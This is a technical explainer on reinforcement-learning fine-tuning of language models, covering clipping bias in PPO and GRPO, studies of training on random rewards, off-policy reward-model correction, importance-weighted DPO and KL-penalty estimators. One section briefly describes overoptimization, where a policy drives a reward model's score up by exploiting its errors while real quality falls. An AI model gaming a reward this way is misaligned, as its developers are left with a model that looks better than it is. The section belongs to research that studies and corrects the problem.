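Token-level ratios don't correct the distribution of prefixes, and clipping adds another bias. Suppose a token appears at the same prefix in many responses, with an advantage of +1 in 60% of them and −1 in the rest. Its average advantage is 0.2, so training should make it more likely. But if its ratio is 1.3, clipping sets the gradient to zero in all the positive cases. The average gradient changes from $0.2\,\nabla r_t$ to $-0.4\,\nabla r_t$, so training makes the token less likely.

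Below the interval, the bias has the opposite sign because clipping zeroes the gradient for samples with negative advantages. When a token's advantage is positive in some samples and negative in others, clipping therefore tends to move its ratio toward the interval.

The limits are relative, so a likely token can gain more probability than a rare one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) compares a token with a probability of 0.85 to one with a probability of 0.02. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the rare token reaches the upper limit at 0.024, a gain of 0.004. The likely token's upper limit is 1.02, so that token can rise to 1 without reaching it. The same is true of any token that starts above 0.83. Only the lower limit can take effect for these tokens, and the bias it causes always raises their probability.

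### Clipping matters more than the weight it limits

Yao et al. separated the effects of clipping and importance weighting in a simplified version of GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems with three versions of the update. The first used both clipping and importance weights. The second used the ratio to decide which gradients to delete but did not multiply the remaining gradients by it. The third used neither clipping nor weights.

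With an interval of 0.8 to 1.2, the two clipped versions and standard GRPO performed almost identically, while training without clipping collapsed. The result held in several off-policy settings, including one where the sampler received new parameters only every 16 steps and training lagged another 8 steps behind generation. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to use software tools gave similar results. The weights probably made little difference because most ratios that aren't clipped are close to 1.

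The exact limits mattered less than having some limit. Widening the interval to 0.4–3.0, without weights, made learning faster and kept it stable in every setting except one that used only data from the initial model.

That exception is consistent with a problem that clipping does not solve. In an example from Yao et al., a fixed sampler chooses among three actions with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. Without importance weights, the push toward each action is its sampling probability times its advantage. The push is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13 for the second action but only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.04 for the best one, so training settles on the second. Importance weights would correct the direction of the update, whereas clipping can only slow the policy's movement until fresh data arrive.

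Su and colleagues derived a bound on the bias itself, for a version of PPO in which a second model, the critic, estimates the advantages. Their bound on the average squared gradient of the true objective includes a clipping term of

$$8\,G^2A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\left(1+\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the limit on KL divergence, $G$ limits the gradient of the log-probabilities, and $A_{\max}$ limits the advantages. The final factor is 36 for $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 121 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. If $\kappa$ stays the same, halving the interval makes this term more than three times as large, because a narrower interval can delete more of the gradient. A narrow interval is therefore not automatically the cautious choice.

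This is an upper bound, and the actual bias need not change with it. In practice a narrower interval may also reduce the divergence. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the term disappears only if $\kappa$ shrinks toward zero during training. The proof also makes assumptions about the critic and the minimum action probability that large language models are unlikely to satisfy in any useful form.

### Training on random rewards

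Random rewards test the bias directly. If a coin flip decides each response's reward, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. When most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized answers are too, so the rewards don't favor correct answers on average. GRPO's advantages average zero, so the average policy gradient is also zero.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless found large gains when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for only wrong answers, and 29.1 points with true rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the false and uninformative rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models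 mostly stayed the same or got worse.

Their explanation was clipping. If training uses each response in only one update, its random advantage is independent of the current ratio, and the average clipped gradient for a token is

$$\mu\times\begin{cases}\nabla r_t & \text{if } r_t<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le r_t\le 1+\varepsilon,\\ -\nabla r_t & \text{if } r_t>1+\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

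where $\mu$ is half the average absolute advantage, or about 0.48 for groups of 16 responses and a fair coin. Clipping can therefore produce an average update from pure noise. Shao and colleagues argue that the asymmetry between likely and rare tokens then strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to write Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. This habit can't account for the whole gain, because accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points if every answer had contained code and code answers had stayed equally accurate. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training.

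Shao and colleagues then removed clipping, either by switching it off in the loss or by changing the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update and every ratio stayed at 1. Neither method gave a consistent gain over 650 steps. However, the runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs with clipping switched off varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. In their revised abstract from February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping bias and add that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

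### Leaked problems and low baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem exactly.

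Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. True rewards steadily improved its accuracy, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers. But long calculations also require different skills from competition problems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leaked data. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and other spurious rewards still work without contamination if the model is already strong at the task. Contamination also doesn't explain why an update that averages zero would bring out memorized answers.

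Part of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* subtracts about 15 points to correct for this, which leaves a gain of about 5 points from random rewards and 15 from true ones.

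The prompt explains at least some of the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps each question in a fixed dialogue format, greatly lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement during training only brought the model back to its accuracy without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the group behind the original experiment, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did.

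### Do the gains require clipping?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards, using several algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, which follows an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, and with REBEL, which fits reward differences by regression. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another.

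Oertell and colleagues found the same bias in a problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO favoured whichever action was initially more likely. They attribute the bias to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and dividing by the standard deviation. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that a bias exists, but not the idea that it reliably helps.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead conclude, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, that clipping provides no useful learning signal. They repeated the experiment with Shao and colleagues' settings but a different prompt, and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also proved that, for these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

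The bound alone doesn't establish that, because it compares typical sizes, and random pushes partly cancel over many updates while a consistent bias accumulates. A bias that always pointed the same way would catch up with random pushes 17 times its size after about 300 updates. The original runs had more updates than that, with several in each of their 300 steps.

The repeated training runs are stronger evidence. Without clipping, MATH-500 accuracy often rose, and with clipping it sometimes fell. The three studies therefore disagree about the same model:

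| Study | Random rewards with clipping | Random rewards without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Gain of about 21 points | No consistent gain; results depended on the seed |
| Oertell and colleagues | GRPO rose with one seed and fell with another | No change with RLOO or REBEL |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy sometimes fell | Accuracy often rose |

RLOO and REBEL differ from GRPO in more than clipping, so only the other two studies compare the same algorithm with and without it.

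### Entropy and confidence

Chen and colleagues did find that clipping clearly affected entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible responses. When rewards were random, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that the average probability of the sampled tokens rose only with clipping.

Without clipping, whether entropy rises depends on the starting policy. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for a policy with two choices, a small random update lowers entropy on average if the more likely choice has a probability below 82.4%, and raises it if that probability is higher. Clipping works against this rise by limiting how much more probability unlikely tokens can gain.

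Lower entropy did not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because concentrating probability on a model's most likely answers helps only if those answers tend to be correct. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If eight of the 16 responses in a group are right, true rewards, measured relative to the group average, would give the right answers a total of 4. If 14 are right, the total would be 1.75. Random rewards give the right answers a total of 0 on average in both cases, so the stronger model is expected to lose less of the reward its right answers would have earned. This helps explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less during training. But an average of 0 doesn't explain why accuracy would rise, and the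 loss is just as small for a model with only two right answers.

Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, made steady early gains on competition problems, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. The Llama result does not rule out contamination, because there were signs that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had been trained on MATH-500.

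### The starting model

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test using OLMo-2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The study used newly generated school mathematics problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with a slightly later one, trained on 5 billion more tokens from a more selective mixture that included task-focused data.

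Both checkpoints trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. The table shows accuracy after 500 updates, with 16 runs per row.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
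| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The two rows in each pair had the same number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded, so response quality cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Mao and colleagues argue that that checkpoint already had relevant abilities that it rarely used.

Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one checkpoint's accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it apparently prompted behaviour that random updates could strengthen.

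The gains were unreliable. In ordinary training, where the model generates new responses as it learns, the later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average, but only four of its eight runs produced the large improvements. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Some of the average gain may be due to chance. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so random changes could raise the average.

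*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Leaked test problems and low baselines probably inflated the Qwen results, but leakage cannot be the only cause of the gains, since OLMo-2 improved on new problems. Clipping makes a policy more confident in what it already does, but gains in runs without clipping suggest that improvement does not require it. Results also depend on the starting model and vary widely between random seeds. Separating the effect of clipping from chance would therefore take many runs with different seeds but the same model and prompt, all tested on new problems.

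## Reward models and KL penalties as the model drifts

PPO clipping compares the current policy only with the one that generated the latest batch. If a token's probability rises by 20% with each batch, it is more than six times higher after ten batches. Over a whole training run, a language model can therefore move far from the model it started as.

The reward model learns from the starting model's responses, and the KL penalty measures how far the current model has moved from the starting model. Correcting the reward model for this drift and estimating the KL penalty both use the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which training makes extreme.

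### How a reward model goes out of date

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A reward model learns to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. The loss has the same form as DPO's, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, but the margin between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ is $m=R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)$. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, $\pi$, to produce responses with high scores.

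As $\pi$ moves, its responses stop resembling the ones people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality that people see stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

A reward model that cannot match human preferences everywhere will be wrong about some responses, and training it on old responses makes it most accurate on the kinds the old policy tended to produce. Collecting more comparisons of old responses doesn't change that. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, enough of these comparisons would in principle be sufficient to train it, without any correction for the change in policy.

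### The weight of a pair

Importance weighting makes old comparisons represent the current policy on average. Each pair's loss gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the annotator's choice cancel, because neither depends on which model wrote the responses. The weight is large only if training has made both responses likelier. If it has made one 100 times likelier and the other 100 times less likely, the weight is 1.

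Multiplying two ratios makes the variance grow quickly. Suppose the logarithm of each response's ratio is normally distributed, and let $D$ be the KL divergence between the current and starting models. The average squared ratio is then $e^{2D}$ for a single response and $e^{4D}$ for a pair. Under this assumption, the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used would have an effective sample size of about 5,100 at $D = 1$, about 93 at $D = 2$, and less than 2 at $D = 3$.

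The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once that weight reaches about 200. A pair has a weight that large if the current policy is 14 times as likely as the starting model to write each of its two responses. Even with smaller weights, a network that fits every comparison may learn nearly the same reward model as it would without weighting.

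### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

In each round, Ackermann and colleagues' method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, computes weights for the original comparisons under the new policy, and uses those weights to retrain the reward model. It also resets the optimizer and the critic, and measures the KL penalty from the new policy instead of the starting model. In their timing test, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

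A large reward model labeled the pairs and judged the results in place of human annotators. When the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts, its win rate against reference summaries, averaged over three seeds, was 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% after three rounds. Three other models gained 9 to 28 points on summaries, but gains on chatbot data were only about 3 points. With GPT-4.1 nano as both annotator and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

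To control the variance, the method replaces $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001.$$

This removes almost all of the weighting. A weight of a billion becomes 1.002, and a weight of a billionth becomes 0.98. The reward model therefore trains on nearly the same loss as before, so nearly all of the original bias remains.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that using this exponent roughly amounts to taking a geometric mean of the token ratios in their chatbot data. For responses of 106 tokens, however, a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.01 if it covers one response, or about 0.005 if it covers both.

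Their ablation on summaries, with one run per version, suggests that much of the gain comes from elsewhere:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimizer and critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the new policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Weakening the penalty in PPO did not match the full method. The ablation does not test retraining the reward model with equal weights, which could help by itself because a new reward model has different random errors for the policy to exploit.

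The win rate also did not change consistently with the strength of the weighting. In another single-seed test, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 without the $\alpha$ adjustment gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

The clearest support for the weights comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. With the exact weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while PPO stagnated. The reward model was too small to be accurate everywhere, and the low dimension kept the ratios manageable.

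### Importance weights in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it also learns from the starting model's responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that multiplying DPO's loss by $w$ gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy. An earlier method, WPO, multiplies the loss by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the starting model's. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the starting model gives every response the same probability.

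The weights are fixed when a reward model trains on weighted pairs, but in weighted DPO they depend on the model being trained, which makes propensity overfitting possible. The DPO loss is always positive, so the model can lower the weighted loss by making both recorded responses in a pair unlikely, which shrinks the pair's weight. Treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient removes this direct incentive, but pairs that the model has made unlikely still drop out of training.

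Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training. A falling ratio is a warning sign of propensity overfitting, but they interpret it as a benefit because the updates shrink as the model leaves the region its data cover, which has an effect much like early stopping.

They also cap the weight, although their printed formula has "max" where it should have "min". The best cap they tested was about 2.7 (a logarithm of 1). If the log-ratios are normally distributed, this cap keeps on average 49% of the total weight at a divergence of 1, 4% at 5, and 0.3% at 10. With weak regularization, their policies stopped at a divergence of about 30, where the cap would leave almost none of the weight, so it may do more to stop training than to correct it.

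Stopping can be useful. On summaries, with the lowest setting of DPO's constant $\beta$, weighted DPO kept improving or stayed level, while most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. Weighted DPO also had a much lower divergence. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, weighted DPO had a win rate of 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, weighted DPO scored 6.33%, DPO scored 5.81%, and χPO, another regularized method, scored 6.85%.

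### Doubly robust preference optimization

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) brought doubly robust estimators to language models. These estimators use weights only to correct a model's predictions. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues adapted them to paired comparisons, estimating the probability that people prefer a response from the current policy to one from the starting model.

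Let $g(y,y')$ be a preference model's predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $Z$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first recorded response and 0 otherwise. With $w_a=\pi(y_a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)$, each recorded pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[g(y,y_1)+g(y,y_2)\big]+\tfrac12\,(w_1-w_2)\big(Z-g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The first part compares new responses with the recorded ones, and the second corrects the preference model where it mispredicted the annotator's choice. Suppose the preference model gave the first response a 60% chance of being chosen, and the annotator chose it. If the ratios for the two responses are 3 and 0.5, the correction adds ½ × (3 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

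The ratios appear separately here instead of as a product because only one of the two competing responses comes from the current policy. In the example with normally distributed log-ratios, the average squared ratio at a divergence of 3 is about 400 instead of 160,000.

The bias is at most proportional to the error in the preference model times the error in the assumed starting policy, so it vanishes if either is exactly right. This property, called double robustness, doesn't protect against drift, because the proof assumes that the ratios stay below a fixed limit.

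Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews with a 7-billion-parameter model. The wrong preference model gave random probabilities, and the wrong starting policy was the model before fine-tuning. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated probability.

| Models used | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0188 | 0.0166 |
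| Wrong starting policy | 0.0214 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.0693 | 0.0460 |

When the preference model was wrong, tripling the data barely reduced the error, which corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.13. According to the theory, this error should go to zero. The researchers capped the ratios at 100 in this test, which is probably why it didn't.

During training, the method limits each ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, the correction then has about 70% of its proper weight at a divergence of 1 and 8% at 10. As the policy drifts, the method relies increasingly on the preference model alone and has less protection against that model's errors. Unlike PPO clipping, these limits do not remove the gradient, so training can keep raising or lowering a response's probability after its ratio has passed a limit.

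An automatic judge preferred the method's summaries to robust DPO's 65.0% of the time. On dialogue, one version of the method beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. Unlike DPO, the method also generates two or three new responses per prompt during training and scores them with the preference model, so the comparisons with DPO methods don't isolate the effect of the weighted correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that variance remains a concern when the two policies differ substantially, even with the limits.

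### Fresh labels

If people label new pairs from the current policy, every weight is 1 at first. This avoids the variance and covers responses that the starting model would almost never write. In the earlier example, at a divergence of 2, about 100 fresh comparisons would be worth as much as all 278,496 old ones. But labeling costs money and takes time, and the new labels also go out of date as training continues.

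Automatic preference labels cost less than human ones but may not be good enough. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that generates new responses, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as preferred. On summarization with Pythia 1B, the method's win rate was 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between seeds. Other developers label new response pairs with an existing reward model, but that model's errors carry over into the labels.

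Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues, which found that training on new responses gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence. However, neither they nor Ackermann and colleagues compare importance weighting with buying a modest number of fresh labels, which is the choice a developer faces.

### Estimating the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages drift directly. Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current policy's responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples.

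Let $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled token or response. The simplest estimator of the KL divergence, K1, is $-\ln r$. It is unbiased, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it has high variance and can be negative, even though the KL divergence never is.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommended half the squared logarithm, now known as K2, as a biased estimate with low variance. He also explained how to remove the bias while keeping the variance low. The result is K3:

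$$r-1-\ln r.$$

K3 is never negative. The average of $r$ under the current policy is 1, so K3's first two terms, $r$ and $-1$, cancel on average, and the remaining term averages to the KL divergence. They cancel only for samples from the current policy, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

Schulman's note is about estimating the value. GRPO puts K3 in the loss and differentiates it, which requires a different property.

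### An unbiased value with the wrong gradient

Changing the policy affects the average of an estimate $f$ in two ways: it changes $f$ for each sample, and it changes which samples are likely. The full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E_\pi[f]=\mathbb E_\pi[\nabla f]+\mathbb E_\pi[f\,\nabla\ln\pi].$$

Standard software treats the samples as fixed and computes only the first term. Because $\nabla r=-r\,\nabla\ln\pi$, the gradient of K3 on a fixed sample is

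$$\nabla(r-1-\ln r)=(1-r)\,\nabla\ln\pi.$$

The average of $\nabla\ln\pi$ over $\pi$ is zero, and multiplying by $r$ turns an average over $\pi$ into one over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This leaves $-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\ln\pi]$, the gradient of the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives this result and compares the three estimators, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same factors.

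| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient on fixed samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1: $-\ln r$ | Right | Zero |
| K2: $\tfrac12(\ln r)^2$ | Biased | Right |
| K3: $r-1-\ln r$ | Right | Gradient of the opposite KL |

K1 has an unbiased value but exerts no average pull toward the starting model. K2 has a biased value but the right gradient.

The factor $1-r$ has no lower limit. Suppose the starting model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and training has reduced the first token's probability to 0.001. When the policy samples that token, $r$ is 500 and the factor is −499, while K2's factor is only −6.2. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of not containing the token, and K3 then does almost nothing to restore its probability, but when the token does appear, the push is very large. On average, K3's push is about 72 times as strong as the correct one.

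K3 also changes which policy is best. Suppose a right answer with a reward of 1 and a wrong answer with a reward of 0 start out equally likely, and $\beta=0.1$. With the intended penalty, the best policy gives the wrong answer 0.005% of the time. With the opposite divergence, it does so 4.8% of the time, because that divergence heavily penalizes making any of the starting model's responses rare. A developer might want that effect, but Tang and Munos consider it a bug because it comes from a term that Schulman added only to reduce variance.

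Even K2 gives only part of the gradient for a sequence if software applies it to each token separately, because an early token affects which prefixes the model reaches later and therefore how far it diverges there. The full gradient multiplies each token's $\nabla\ln\pi$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward.

### Weighting before differentiating

Suppose the samples come from an older policy $\mu$, and let $w=\pi/\mu$. The average of $w$ times K3 over $\mu$ equals the KL divergence for every $\pi$, so its gradient is right as well:

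$$\nabla\big[w\,(r-1-\ln r)\big]=w\big[(r-1-\ln r)+(1-r)\big]\nabla\ln\pi=-w\ln r\,\nabla\ln\pi.$$

The terms with $r$ cancel, which leaves K2's gradient multiplied by the weight $w$. The software has to differentiate $w$ too. If it treats $w$ as a constant, the factor is still $1-r$ and the average is still the gradient of the opposite divergence. Differentiating $w$ matters even with fresh samples, when $w$ equals 1 but its gradient is not zero.

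The *DeepSeek-V3.2* technical report (2025) uses this correction, with $w$ as each token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. According to the report, the unbiased gradient removes systematic errors and helps training converge stably. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an alternative estimator with K3's value and K2's gradient. This estimator is unbiased for fresh samples, but like the others, it becomes biased on old samples unless they are weighted.

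The weight adds no variance with fresh samples, and the correction avoids K3's extreme factors, but with old samples the variance depends on how far the policy has drifted. Suppose the starting and old policies both give a token a probability of 1%, and the current policy gives it 50%. Without the weight, the token's average contribution to K2's gradient is 50 times too small. The weight of 50 corrects this, but makes the average square of the contribution 50 times as large as it would be with fresh samples.

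As in the policy gradient, token ratios also leave the prefixes uncorrected, and using their full product instead would add far more variance.

### Training with different KL estimators

Tang and Munos found little difference between K3 and the correct gradient when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to solve math problems while staying close to its starting point, where the two KL divergences are nearly equal. The difference was clear when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with a large divergence at the start. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, K3 made little progress, and the full sequence gradient did best.

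In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared K1 and K3 by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. They put each estimator either in the loss, which gives the first term of the full gradient, or in the reward, which gives the second.

| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable |
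| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the reward also produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Putting K1 in the loss should have much the same effect as using no penalty, but the noise it adds can still do harm. With this setup, Qwen became unstable at two of the four penalty strengths tested and Llama at three.

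A plausible explanation for the collapse with K3 in the reward is that, for a single token, the average gradient equals the correct gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the correct gradient of the penalty with respect to its log-odds is −0.20, so gradient descent raises the probability. K3 in the loss gives −0.40, which has the correct sign but is too large. K3 in the reward gives +0.20, which lowers the probability further.

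K3 in the loss can also fail when $r$ covers a whole response. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studied models that generate text by refining many tokens at once. Training was stable with K2 but unstable with K3, which produced spikes in the gradient. If the current model is $e^{10}$ times less likely than the starting model to write a response, K2's factor is −10 and K3's is about −22,000.

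Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could still stabilize training on samples from older policies, although none of the configurations they studied has an unbiased gradient in that case.
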